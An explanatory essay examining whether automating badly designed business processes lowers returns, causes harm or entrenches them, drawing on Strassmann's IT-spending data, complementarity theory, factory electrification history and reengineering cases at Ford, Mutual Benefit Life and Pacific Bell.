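# Automating broken processes: what past enterprise IT adoption shows, and whether it applies to AI

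## What "automating a broken process" means

Automating a broken process means using software to do a badly designed piece of a firm's work without changing the design. Management writers were warning against something like it before most firms owned a computer. The usual slogan is that software only makes a bad process go wrong faster. Economists, consultants and, more recently, researchers running experiments with AI tools have gathered relevant evidence, but much of it concerns slightly different claims that sound similar.

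A business process is a linked series of tasks, often crossing departments, that produces one result. To buy printer toner, for example, an employee fills in a request and a manager approves it. The purchasing department picks a supplier and sends a purchase order. Someone at the loading dock counts the boxes and records the delivery. A clerk in the accounts department checks the supplier's invoice against the order and the delivery record, and the firm pays if all three agree. Each department may do its own part well, but the process can still take six weeks because nobody is in charge of all of it.

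Firms have used several generations of software for work like this. From the 1950s they used batch data processing, in which a central computer processed many similar records, such as a month's payroll, in a single run. Enterprise resource planning (ERP), which spread in the 1990s, combines finance, purchasing, stock, payroll and similar functions in one package, so that a delivery recorded at the dock shows up at once in accounts. Robotic process automation uses a script, rather than a physical robot, to imitate a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. The script copies figures from one program's screen into another's without changing either program. Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. For example, it might read the invoice, look up the order, write to the supplier about a discrepancy and release the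 payment.

A firm can use most of these technologies for as-is automation, where software does the existing steps unchanged. Or it can redesign the process radically around what the technology makes possible, which people in the 1990s called reengineering. Robotic process automation favors as-is automation by design. ERP favors changing the process, since the package comes with a purchasing procedure built in, and a firm that prefers its own procedure has to pay to customize the software to fit it.

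### What counts as broken

The word "broken" covers quite different faults, and software does not act on them all in the same way.

Suppose a toner order needs a second manager's signature, and that manager never reads what he signs. If the firm automates this step, the signature takes a second instead of a day, though it still serves no purpose. Deleting the step would have been better and cheaper than automating it, but it is hard to call the firm worse off than before.

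Or suppose the trouble lies in the handoffs between departments. The request waits in one tray and then another, and a clerk in accounts retypes the order number and gets a digit wrong. An integrated package removes the retyping and most of the waiting. The slogan may be backwards for this fault, because a firm that loses more time between departments has more to gain from the package.

Automating a rule that has outlived its reason can make things worse, because software may enforce the rule more strictly than people did. Say the finance director must approve any order above $500, a limit the firm set decades ago when $500 was a lot of money. When orders were on paper, staff quietly ignored the limit if it made no sense. A program blocks every order above the limit until the director approves it.

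A process can also be broken because its incentives reward the wrong thing. If purchasing staff earn a bonus on discounts off the list price, they will buy five years of toner at a time, and better software will help them find bigger discounts and buy even more. Bad data can be worse. If one supplier appears in the records under three spellings, the firm can pay the same invoice twice, and the only safeguard may be a clerk who remembers paying it last week. Automation can remove that clerk without fixing the duplicate records. The slogan therefore seems plausible for bad incentives and bad data, but rather weak for slow handoffs.

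Outsiders also struggle to tell which steps are broken. The three-way check of order, delivery record and invoice exists partly to stop any single employee from inventing a supplier and paying himself, though it can look like the same work done three times. Accountants call this separation of duties, and a redesign that cuts the check to save time also removes a control against fraud. Other odd-looking steps reflect local knowledge. A clerk who phones one supplier before every order may be wasting ten minutes, or she may know that the supplier's catalog is always out of date. A programmer won't learn that from the manuals or the official flow chart.

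This makes "broken" a judgment, and people tend to make it after they know how the software project turned out. Managers find that the process was a mess when a project goes badly, but few people look for such problems when it goes well. Sorting firms this way will always confirm the slogan, so a fair test has to assess the process before the software is introduced.

### Where the idea comes from

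Redesigning office work is older than the computer. *The Roots Of Business Process Reengineering* (Strassmann, 1995) dates it as a formal discipline to the early 1920s, when it was called "Methods and Procedures Analysis". Paul Strassmann, who had run computing at Xerox, was criticizing the reengineering boom of the 1990s, which followed Michael Hammer's 1990 article urging managers to obliterate bad work instead of automating it. He thought the boom had added no new technique, only an insistence on radical change.

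The best-known early version of the warning comes from the management writer Peter Drucker and was not about computers. Drucker distinguished efficiency (doing things right) from effectiveness (doing the right things). *Efficiency is concerned with doing things right* (O'Toole, 2021) traces a remark of this kind to an article he published in *Harvard Business Review* in May 1963. Barry Popik found a report of a 1964 address in which Drucker complained that most businesses wasted their resources "doing a little more effectively what should not be done at all". Popik's *Management is doing things right; leadership is doing the right things* also records a later version from a 1975 *Harvard Business Review* collection: nothing is so useless as "doing with great efficiency what should not be done at all". Popik's entry does not name the chapter's author, but the passage draws Drucker's distinction,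 and the collection most likely reprints the 1963 article. The wording in the Drucker Institute's *The Drucker Quote Library* differs slightly, but the idea is securely Drucker's and dates from the early 1960s.

Drucker was thinking about what a business chooses to do in the first place. One of his examples, which Popik found in a 1969 book for college trustees, is an engineering department that produces beautiful blueprints for the wrong product. Better drafting would not help. Drucker's word, "useless", describes wasted effort, which is a milder criticism than saying the work does damage.

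In the mid-1980s, Strassmann was already listing the ways firms misused information technology, and the first on his list was buying a computer to mechanize an existing process. His example was a university that automates its fundraising letters to alumni without asking why they stopped giving. In *Will big spending on computers guarantee profitability?*, Strassmann (1997) made the point more generally, writing that identical machines running identical software can serve one firm very well, yet they "will make things worse in an enterprise that has inferior management".

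Strassmann had data, unlike most people who repeat the idea. At Xerox he obtained computer budgets and financial results for more than 50 operating divisions that sold the same products against the same competitors. The divisions had comparable computer budgets and applications, but their profits varied enormously, and his 1974 analysis found no correlation between computer budgets and profits. Over the following years he widened the sample to 84 companies by 1985, later to 292, and finally to 539 corporations with results for 1994. Each time, the plot of profitability against computer spending showed no pattern. Among the banks in the sample, Wells Fargo and BankAmerica spent the same on computers, but Wells Fargo performed twice as well. NationsBank spent fifteen times as much as Regions Financial, and their profitability was nearly identical. Strassmann concluded that what people did with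 the computers made the difference.

The scatter plot supports only a weaker claim, that knowing a firm's computer budget does not help predict its profits. Something else must determine profits, and management is a sensible candidate, but a plot of only spending and profit cannot show that management is the cause. Strassmann (1996), in *The Value Of Computers, Information and Knowledge*, measures management by dividing a firm's profit, after a charge for the shareholders' capital, by the cost of its management. Because profit is part of this measure, a firm with poor profits tends to score as poorly managed, so the measure cannot independently test whether bad management undermines the benefits of computers.

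Strassmann came closest to quantifying actual damage in his 1997 article, where he remarked that the correlation had become slightly negative as the sample grew, with heavier spending relative to employment going along with larger losses. That is a correlation across firms, and the influence can run in more than one direction. He had reported in 1996 that profitable companies spent extra on computers because they could afford to. His description of computers' effects also changed. In the 1996 article he called them catalysts and said that different people get different results from the same technology, but a year later he said they make things worse. His data do not show which claim is right.

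The version most people encounter today, attributed to Bill Gates, is that automation applied to an efficient operation will magnify the efficiency, and "automation applied to an inefficient operation will magnify the inefficiency". O'Reilly's *Gates' Rule of Automation*, an entry in a design handbook, treats this as a named principle, although it calls the claim about efficient operations perhaps oversimple. RSA's *Can online markets tackle poverty* (2010) quotes the line without a source and asks whether it is true. *Food for Thought*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, credits Gates's book *The Road Ahead* and applies the line to companies now adopting AI. Buteau, in *Lessons from Bill Gates*, credits Gates's website instead. Gates may well have written it, but the quotation has no confirmed primary source and can only safely be described as "attributed to Gates". Even a genuine quotation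 would only show that a successful software executive held the opinion.

Magnifying an inefficiency does not always harm a firm. Suppose an invented firm handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Software lets it handle 2,000 at the same error rate. Wrong invoices rise from 50 to 100, so in one sense the inefficiency has doubled, but correct ones rise from 950 to 1,900. If each correct invoice is worth $10 to the firm and each wrong one costs it $100, its monthly gain rises from $4,500 to $9,000, less the price of the software. If each wrong invoice costs $250 instead, a monthly loss of $3,000 becomes a loss of $6,000. Magnification alone hurts only when the process was already losing money, which returns to Drucker's point about work that should not be done at all. To harm a process that was making money, software must do something else, such as raise the error rate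 or cost more than it saves.

### Three readings of the claim

The slogan can mean at least three things, and each leads to different advice. Economics has a formal version of these meanings, but the differences are easy to explain in words.

The weakest reading is lower return, meaning that technology helps badly organized firms less than well organized ones. Suppose two firms install the same invoice software. The one with clean supplier records cuts two weeks from its payment time, while the one with messy records cuts two days. On this reading, the messy firm may still be right to buy the software, but it should expect a smaller benefit and might get more by cleaning up its records as well.

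To support the lower-return claim, a researcher needs data on well organized and badly organized firms, both with and without the technology, and a measure of organization taken before adoption. The researcher can then compare the gain from the technology in each group. Showing that well organized firms with computers outperform badly organized firms with computers is not enough, because well organized firms would probably perform better even without computers.

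Added harm is the much stronger claim that the technology leaves a badly organized firm worse off than before. For example, a new system might pay duplicate invoices that a clerk used to catch, and the losses might exceed the savings in wages. If this is the usual outcome, a firm with messy records should keep its clerk and paper system until it has cleaned up the records.

Evidence of added harm has to show that the firm did worse than it would have done without the technology. A disappointing project does not show that, and neither does one that ran over budget but left the firm with a better system. Almost any large installation disrupts work for a while, so a six-month dip that then reverses is a temporary effect of adoption rather than lasting damage. The hardest part is showing that the old process caused the harm. A firm with excellent purchasing can still suffer badly if the installers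 lose half its order records, but that harm comes from a botched installation and should not count as evidence for the slogan.

The third reading, entrenchment, is that a process becomes harder to change once a firm has built it into software. A manager could once have dropped the $500 approval rule with a memo, but now the change needs a programmer, testing and matching changes in two other systems, so the rule stays. Strassmann complained in the 1980s that a price change could take a large company six to eight months because its systems were so monolithic. The software may save the firm money every year and still leave it, ten years on, stuck with a process that its newer competitors never had.

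For that reason, a study that ends a year after installation will almost always miss entrenchment. Good evidence would compare the time and money needed to make the same kind of change before and after installation, or compare firms that automated a process early with similar firms that waited. It would also have to allow for paper processes that are hard to change because people defend their forms and signatures, and for software that makes a rule easier to change because one edit updates it in every office.

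## Theory: why the same software pays off in one firm and not in another

Strassmann's plots did not explain why firms with similar computer budgets earned such different profits. Economists usually answer that software is worth more with some ways of organizing work than with others. They call two things complements when having more of one raises the return to the other. Payment software and accurate supplier records are probably complements, since accurate records let the software pay more invoices without human help.

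### Complements and fit

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory for firms in the 1990s, and the review article *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* uses their definition of complementarity. *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1995) applies the theory to factories, and *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) covers organizations in general.

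Take a plant that makes long runs of a few products. It could buy machines that workers can reset quickly, and it could switch to short runs of many products. Quick-change machines are worth little to a plant that hardly ever changes products, while short runs are ruinous on machines that take half a day to reset. With invented numbers, yearly profits in millions of dollars might look like this:

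| | Long runs | Short runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old machines | 10 | 7 |
| Quick-change machines | 8 | 14 |

A cautious manager who tries the new machines first sees profit fall from 10 to 8, and sends them back. If she instead starts with short runs, profit falls to 7. Each trial is a fair test of one change, but the results discourage her from trying the combination that would earn 14. Milgrom and Roberts used mathematics that suits all-or-nothing choices like these because it does not require the smooth curves that most economic models assume.

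The plant earning 10 is well organized for its old machines, yet it would lose money by changing only the machines. People who talk about a broken process usually mean a different problem, such as messy records or pointless signatures. The slogan is about the quality of a process, whereas the theory of complements is mostly about how well the process fits the technology, and a firm with excellent paper procedures can be a poor fit for software.

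*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of factory. A make-to-order plant waits for orders, keeps little stock and relies on workers to handle exceptions. A make-to-stock plant forecasts demand and keeps inventory in case the forecast is wrong. Forecasting software should help the make-to-stock plant more, even if the make-to-order plant has better managers. Consistent with this, earlier research summarized in the paper found that predictive software raised productivity mainly in plants making large volumes of few products.

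Complementarity also gives managers a reason to change everything at once. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, called reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", and the table shows why he might be right and why this approach is dangerous. A firm that aims for 14 but makes only one of the two changes ends up at 7 or 8. A real firm also has far more than two things to change, and its managers don't know the results of each combination in advance. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* recommends studying many elements together for a similar reason, since a few selected elements capture an organization poorly.

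### An equation for lower return and added harm

A short equation helps to separate lower return from added harm:

Y = a + bT + cM + dTM

Here Y is the firm's performance, T is 1 if the firm has the technology and 0 if it does not, and M is the quality of its organization before the technology arrives. Performance is a + cM without the technology and a + b + cM + dM with it. The effect of the technology is the difference, b + dM. The interaction, d, is how much that effect grows when M rises by one point.

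Now compare two invented technologies. The effect of one is 1 + 0.5M and the effect of the other is −2 + M.

| Quality of organization (M) | Effect when it is 1 + 0.5M | Effect when it is −2 + M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +3 | +2 |

The interaction is positive in both columns, so the best organized firms gain most from either technology. But the first technology helps every firm, including the worst organized, while the second harms any firm with M below 2. A positive d is therefore evidence that worse organized firms get a lower return, but it doesn't show that the technology harms them. Showing harm also requires an estimate of b and evidence that some real firms fall below the break-even point, M = −b/d.

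Researchers often rescale M so that the average firm scores 0 and one point is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms are spread around the average. Then b is the effect on an average firm. If b is 4 percent and d is 2 percent, the technology harms only firms more than two standard deviations below average, which is about 2 percent of firms if the scores follow a bell curve. If b is 1 percent and d is still 2 percent, the share rises to about 31 percent. These shares may be off, because most of the data come from firms near the middle and the straight line may not hold for firms with the lowest scores.

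The equation leaves out the price of the technology. If the first technology costs 2 units, its net effect becomes −1 + 0.5M, and a firm with M = 1 loses money even though the software improved its work. A well-informed manager at that firm would buy neither technology. Harm should therefore be fairly rare among firms that choose freely and judge themselves accurately. It should be more common where managers misjudge their own organization, or where a parent company makes every division install the same package.

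Mathematically, d does not have to be positive either. Firms with the slowest handoffs may gain the most from an integrated package. In that case d would be negative, and even the lower-return claim would be false.

### Adding the cost of change

The equation compares performance at one moment, so it doesn't cover entrenchment, which concerns what a firm can do later. One way to add entrenchment is to let K, the cost of changing the process, rise with the technology, T, so that K = k + hT, where h > 0.

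For example, a hypothetical firm can change its purchasing process for $30,000 while it works on paper. Once the process is in software, the same change costs $150,000, so k is $30,000 and h is $120,000. The software costs $50,000 and saves $40,000 a year for five years, a net gain of $150,000. Then someone thinks of a better procedure worth $100,000 over five years. If the firm still worked on paper, it would adopt the procedure and gain $70,000, but after automating it turns the procedure down because the change would cost more than it brings in.

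The automated firm is stuck with its current process, but it is still $80,000 ahead. If there are three such improvements, each worth the full $100,000, the paper firm gains $210,000 and automation looks like a mistake. So entrenchment matters most where good changes are frequent, and it can occur even when the technology helped every firm on the day it was installed. For rules that software makes easier to change, h is negative.

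Hammer's complaint that companies were "embedding outdated processes in silicon and software" sounds like entrenchment. His other complaint, that heavy spending on computers had brought disappointing results, is about lower return. He did not claim in either complaint that the computers had left firms worse off.

### Bottlenecks

A simpler reason for a poor return is that software often speeds up a step that was not causing the delay. Hammer reported an insurer's estimate that staff worked on an application for 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in process. The application spent the rest of that time waiting, mostly between departments.

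Software that halves the 17 minutes of working time saves 8.5 minutes of a 22-day wait (31,680 minutes), or about 0.03 percent. Even software that did all the work instantly would leave the customer waiting almost 22 days. Hammer did not name the insurer or explain how it made the estimate, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too low. If staff spent 170 minutes on each application, ten times the estimate, halving the work would still cut the wait by less than half a percent.

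The insurer might still have good reason to buy the software. Saving 8.5 minutes on each of 100,000 applications a year would free about 14,000 hours, or the work of seven full-time employees. But it would do little to serve customers faster. To do that, the firm needs to remove the waiting, perhaps with a shared database that lets one person handle the whole application.

Speeding up one stage can also just move the backlog to a later stage. Suppose another insurer receives 60 applications each working day during a busy month. Clerks can enter 50 a day, underwriters can assess 40, and a third team can issue 45 policies, so the firm finishes 40 a day. After 20 working days, 200 applications are waiting for the clerks and another 200 for the underwriters.

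The firm then buys software that doubles the clerks' speed. They now enter all 60 applications on the day they arrive, and their own figures improve. The underwriters still assess 40 a day, so after 20 days they have 400 files waiting instead of 200. The firm still finishes 40 a day, and the average customer waits as long as before. Doubling the underwriters' speed would have raised output, but only to 45 a day, the most that the third team can issue.

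In the example so far, the software has wasted only the money spent on it. It could also do harm if a longer pile slows down the underwriters. Suppose that for every 100 files in their pile, they get enough phone calls to complete one fewer assessment a day. Near the end of the month, they would lose about two assessments a day without the software and about four with it. The bottleneck alone only prevents a gain. Harm requires an extra effect, such as these calls, which someone has to observe.

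### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing takes time and labor, and statisticians are bad at counting what it produces. They count a new warehouse as an investment, but when a firm spends the same sum on working out new procedures and training people to use them, they mostly see the cost. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled the resulting error in measured productivity and called it the productivity J-curve. They use "productivity" to mean total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labor, capital and materials used to make it.

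A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year. It installs new software and moves 10 employees to redesigning its processes for a year. Sales fall to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the redesign is worth the $1 million in lost sales, the firm has produced as much as before, with $9 million of goods and $1 million of process improvements.

The next year all 100 employees are back at their usual work and sales reach $10.5 million. Measured productivity is now 17 percent above the year before and 5 percent above its starting level. The extra $500,000 comes from last year's redesign, which is not recorded as one of the firm's inputs. A statistician who counted the redesign as capital would attribute the $500,000 to it and find no change in productivity in either year. The official figures understate productivity growth while the firm is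 investing and overstate it when the investment pays off.

A real fall in output can look the same as an investment. Suppose all 100 employees at a second firm stay in their jobs, but the new system loses orders and sales drop to $9 million. An outsider with only sales and headcount figures cannot tell that the first firm made an investment while the second just lost sales.

Even if the dip is a measurement error, the first firm still had $1 million less in sales that year and had to pay its staff. If its redesign turns out to be useless, the $1 million was a real loss. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) expected measurement problems to grow as new products appeared, but he also expected real costs, including money spent on "blind alleys" that firms would eventually abandon.

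McElheran and colleagues attribute an early dip in productivity at American factories that adopted AI to costly adjustment and not just to mismeasurement, partly because stocks of half-finished goods rose. Without evidence like that, the sponsor of any failing project can use the J-curve as an excuse and say that the project has reached the bottom of the J. That claim deserves attention only if the sponsor can say what the firm is building during the dip and roughly when it should produce returns.

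### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known historical case for patience is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and argued that factories had gained little from electric motors until they were rearranged around the motors, which took about forty years.

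*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change. A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

The first electric motors, in the 1880s and 1890s, replaced only the factory's steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old steam engines, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This was as-is automation, or close to it. It was still a reasonable choice, because the Taftville mill got its power from a dam upriver, and printers and clothing makers elsewhere liked the cleaner, steadier drive. Factories that needed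 a lot of power mostly kept their steam engines at first, because steam was cheaper.

Factories next adopted group drive, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. Finally, unit drive gave each machine its own motor, so the shafts could be removed. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that the benefits went far beyond savings on power. Without heavy shafts overhead, firms could put up lighter, single-story buildings. They could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying things back and forth. They could also alter one department without shutting down the plant.

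Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. In the figures Devine uses, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

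David thought computers in the late 1980s were roughly where electric motors had been around 1900. Many firms were repeating the Taftville arrangement by using personal computers to imitate simple terminals attached to the old mainframe. He also pointed out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth when more than half of production uses it. If the technology cuts costs by a share g and a share s of production uses it, average cost falls to 1 − gs of its original level, and productivity grows at g times the speed of adoption, divided by 1 − gs. Adoption that follows an S-shaped curve is fastest at one half, but average cost is still falling then, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. If the technology cuts costs by a fifth, the peak comes when about 53 percent of production uses it.

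The history mainly supports the claim that automating a broken process brings a lower return. Factories that kept their line shafts gained less from electric motors. The history also shows some entrenchment, but because of the old buildings rather than the new technology. David and Wright blame much of the delay on serviceable plants that were not worth replacing, and Devine notes that a few older factories kept their electrically driven line shafts until the 1960s. The history does not show added harm. The factories with shafts were well designed for steam, and nobody has shown that putting a motor in the basement made them worse.

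The history gives much less certain support for waiting decades for a payoff. David and Wright do not credit electricity alone for the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so firms had strong reasons to save labor and to choose and keep workers more carefully. Investment was high, and utilities had cut their rates. Any of these could have raised productivity in factories that happened to be electrifying.

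The timing and location of the productivity gains also raise doubts. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) adjusted American figures for the business cycle and found that labor productivity accelerated from 1906. Electricity had supplied only 11 percent of factory power in 1904, so the acceleration began well before electricity supplied half. They found accelerations in Britain and Japan too, but not in Germany. In a later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, they added France and concluded that electricity had brought no general boost to productivity across the five countries. Among 108 British industries in the early 1930s, they found at best a moderate link between using more electricity and higher labor productivity.

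Jack Triplett, an economist who specialized in measuring prices, objected that computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the timetable of electrification could tell us little about that of computers. David answered with estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, and the price of electric power by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. He admitted that these were very different periods. In the decade after 1892, which he thought was a fairer comparison, electricity prices fell by only 1.3 percent a year. His stronger reply was about what sets the pace, which he argued depends on how hard it is to rearrange everything else in the factory, not on price.

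Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, give good reason to doubt that reply. They compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in large urban counties near early hydroelectric plants and in similar counties farther away. If cheap electricity helped, the power-intensive industries should have pulled ahead more in the counties near the plants, and by 1900 they had. By 1920, being near a plant was associated with productivity growth about 10 percent faster in a power-intensive industry than in one that used little power. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay David found. The national delay seems to come largely from places where electricity was still expensive or unavailable.

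This comparison measures how far some industries pulled ahead of others, so it cannot give electricity's total effect on the country. But it is better evidence about timing than a national average. *Gains from factory electrification*, by Damron, found a compatible result in individual North Carolina factories. Between 1905 and 1926, those that electrified raised their productivity relative to those that did not. Damron's design is weaker than comparing distances from a dam, because factories that chose to electrify may have differed in other ways.

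This evidence is still fairly consistent with complementarity. Fiszbein and colleagues found that, in counties with cheap power, the industries that used a lot of electricity also added machinery and changed their mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. The gains still came with reorganization, which happened faster than David thought. David had warned in 2000 against using his comparison to predict timing, and said that nothing guaranteed a later surge from computers. The dynamo's history therefore gives a firm little reason to expect later gains from software that has produced none after ten years.

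## Case histories: redesigning work and automating it unchanged

In 1990, the same year as David's dynamo paper, Hammer made a similar argument about offices. He thought most deliberately designed office procedures dated from the 1950s, when information was hard to move. Departments that could not see each other's records needed their own copies and forms, and clerks to reconcile them. Shared databases had made much of this work unnecessary, but companies kept doing it and bought computers to do it faster. Other procedures had developed by accident. In one of his examples, a company still sent foreign accounts to the corner desk because the woman who sat there 20 years earlier spoke French.

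He proposed instead to ask what a process is for and redesign it to serve that purpose. He recommended that one person handle a whole case where possible, that staff record each piece of information only once, and that people who need a result produce it themselves. He described a manufacturer whose purchasing department handled even the smallest orders. Cheap items made up about 35 percent of orders, and processing an order often cost more than the items themselves. The company let each department order them directly from approved vendors and pay with a bank card.

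Davenport and Short (1990), in *The New Industrial Engineering*, reached much the same view as Hammer from research in nineteen companies, but they recommended a more careful method. They advised firms to set goals, choose a few important processes and measure how those processes perform now. Firms should then ask what computers make possible and try a new design on a small scale before extending it, whereas Hammer rejected small steps. Davenport and Short also admitted that companies still had little experience with this kind of redesign.

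### Ford's accounts payable

In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Managers expected that tidier procedures and new computer systems would let them cut about 20 percent of these jobs. Then they looked at Mazda, a Japanese carmaker partly owned by Ford, which had five people doing the same work. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its own department was five times as big as it should be.

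Ford used the usual three-way check. Accounts payable received paper copies of every order and delivery record, and clerks had to match 14 items of data across these and the supplier's invoice before they could pay. They spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up payment while they investigated.

Under the new process, purchasing entered each order in a shared database and sent no copies. When goods arrived, a clerk at the dock looked for the order on a computer. If it was there, the clerk accepted the goods and recorded the delivery; otherwise, the goods went back. The computer then matched the part number, unit of measure and supplier code, and prepared the check. Ford now paid when it received the goods, and asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. At least one supplier kept printing invoices because its accounts depended on them, then threw them away.

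Better software for investigating mismatches would have sped up work that Ford's new process mostly prevented. Removing the invoice left one fewer document to match, and staff at the dock could catch a delivery with no order on record before Ford accepted the goods. The redesign also seems to have kept the main control against fraud, since one department still placed the order and another confirmed the delivery.

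Hammer reported that Ford had cut staff by 75 percent "where it has instituted this new process", but did not say how much of the department that covered. Other accounts omit this qualification. Davenport and Short wrote that Ford had eliminated three quarters of the jobs in the whole function, and Heaton, in *The Reengineering Is Coming*, a recent essay on AI, says the department shrank from 500 people to 125.

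The 20 percent that people usually compare with the 75 percent was Ford's forecast for a project it dropped, so nobody knows what that project would have achieved. If the forecast was right, the more conventional project would still have cut about 100 jobs. The most famous example in the reengineering literature therefore supports the claim that automating a process unchanged brings lower returns than redesigning it, but contains no evidence that it causes added harm.

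Davenport and Short describe a similar case at Westinghouse, which made power equipment. A customer, Portland General Electric, wanted help sending orders electronically. Westinghouse's team estimated that this could bring efficiencies of about 10 percent even if nothing else changed. It estimated that if the customer also let most routine orders bypass its purchasing department, a standard order could take half a day instead of 15 days and cost $10 instead of almost $90.

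### Mutual Benefit Life

Hammer's other main example was Mutual Benefit Life, then the eighteenth-largest life insurer in the United States. A policy application went through as many as 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people. Processing typically took 5 to 25 days, most of it spent passing information between departments.

The company replaced this sequence with a case manager, who handled an application from its arrival until the policy was issued. The case manager's workstation drew on the company's computer systems and ran an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a decision. For difficult cases, the case manager could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days. This improvement is plausible because the redesign removed the handoffs where applications had been waiting.

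The details are less certain, because Thomas Davenport's figures for the same project differ from Hammer's. Davenport described the project in 1990 with James Short and again in Davenport and Nohria (1994), *Case Management and the Integration of Labor*.

| | Hammer (1990) | Davenport and Short (1990) | Davenport and Nohria (1994) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps before | Up to 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Departments or functions | 5 | 12 | 12 |
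| People or jobs | 19 people | Over 100 people, 80 jobs | 80 jobs |
| Time before | 5 to 25 days | Not given | 22 days on average |
| Time after | 2 to 5 days on average | Not given | 2 to 6 days |
| Result | More than twice the volume | Goal of 40% higher productivity, not yet reached | Costs down more than 40% |

Some of the differences may arise because Hammer counted what a single application went through, while Davenport and Short may have counted everyone in the operation. The reported results are harder to reconcile. In the summer of 1990 Hammer wrote that case managers could handle more than twice the company's previous volume of applications, while Davenport and Short described a pilot project that was still a few months short of its goal.

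Hammer did not report what the redesign cost at either company, or whether Mutual Benefit's faster decisions were as good as the old ones. The quality of those decisions matters a lot in life insurance, because if case managers accept too many bad risks, the company finds out years later, when the claims come in.

Mutual Benefit did not last long enough to find out, because New Jersey's insurance regulator took control of it on July 16, 1991, according to the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Inquiry to Mutual Benefit Life Insurance Company*. The company failed because much of the $5.1 billion it had put into commercial mortgages and property, nearly 40 percent of its assets, had gone bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Benefit Insurance Fails After Run on Assets* (1991) reported that worried customers had asked to cash in about $1 billion of policies within weeks. The Geneva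 Association (2015), an insurance research body, also names illiquid real estate as the trigger in its review of insurer failures, and notes that policyholders were eventually paid in full.

This had nothing to do with how the company processed applications. Davenport and Nohria say that the new process was working well until new business declined, and that many other insurers copied it. So the takeover is no reason to doubt that turnaround got faster. It does undercut Hammer's statement that Ford and Mutual Benefit had "achieved competitive leadership as a result" of reengineering, because Mutual Benefit's investments ruined it even though it processed applications well.

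### How the success stories were chosen

Hammer ran a consulting firm that advised companies on information technology, and he based the article partly on work with another consultancy, the Index Group. In strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, Art Kleiner describes how Index's researchers collected stories about redesigned work, which became the basis of a new consulting practice. They had good reason to collect successes, since a company that redesigned its purchasing without benefit would not have made a good story, even if it had followed the same principles as Ford.

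The consultants also applied the reengineering label afterwards. Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, points out that Ford had redesigned its process as part of total quality management, a movement that favors continuous improvement and gives employees some control over it. Hammer and James Champy, the head of Index, later contrasted reengineering with this approach in their 1993 bestseller *Reengineering the Corporation*. Ford is good evidence that a redesigned process can do far better than the old one, but poor evidence that a firm must call in reengineers and design the process from scratch.

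### Pacific Bell's gradual revolution

*The Reality of Business Reengineering* (Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn, 1996) follows a project at Pacific Bell, a regional telephone company, from its design into ordinary use, which makes it more informative than Hammer's account. Pacific Bell sold businesses a service called Centrex, with features such as call forwarding and conference calls. Setting up the service took 5 to 15 days. An order involved 8 to 10 people from several departments and often went through 11 computer systems.

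In 1991 a 13-member team spent 60 days designing a replacement from scratch. For 80 percent of orders, one case manager would handle the order, using packages of features already programmed into the network. For the rest, specialists in different places would work on the order simultaneously through new software. The team hoped to cut internal costs by 75 to 80 percent and eliminate errors.

In a 60-day trial in early 1992, an average order took 2.3 days instead of five. But the trial covered only simple orders, and the four people who ran it were high-performing volunteers. The software that was supposed to connect specialists in different places wasn't ready, so the company put the team in one room.

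Pacific Bell then let each of its seven regions adopt the parts of the design that suited it. About 70 percent of employees belonged to a union, which had to agree to any new jobs. Two regions avoided negotiating with the union by keeping the old jobs and moving the people who worked on Centrex orders into the same location.

By the end of 1993, five regions were running pilots. Costs per order had fallen by 36 to 50 percent in the four regions that could measure the change, a large drop but well short of the goal. The rollout was on track to take 30 to 36 months instead of the planned 18. One regional manager estimated that 80 percent of his productivity gain came from seating the team together and the rest from new technology. His figure is a guess, but it fits the results in the regions that changed little else.

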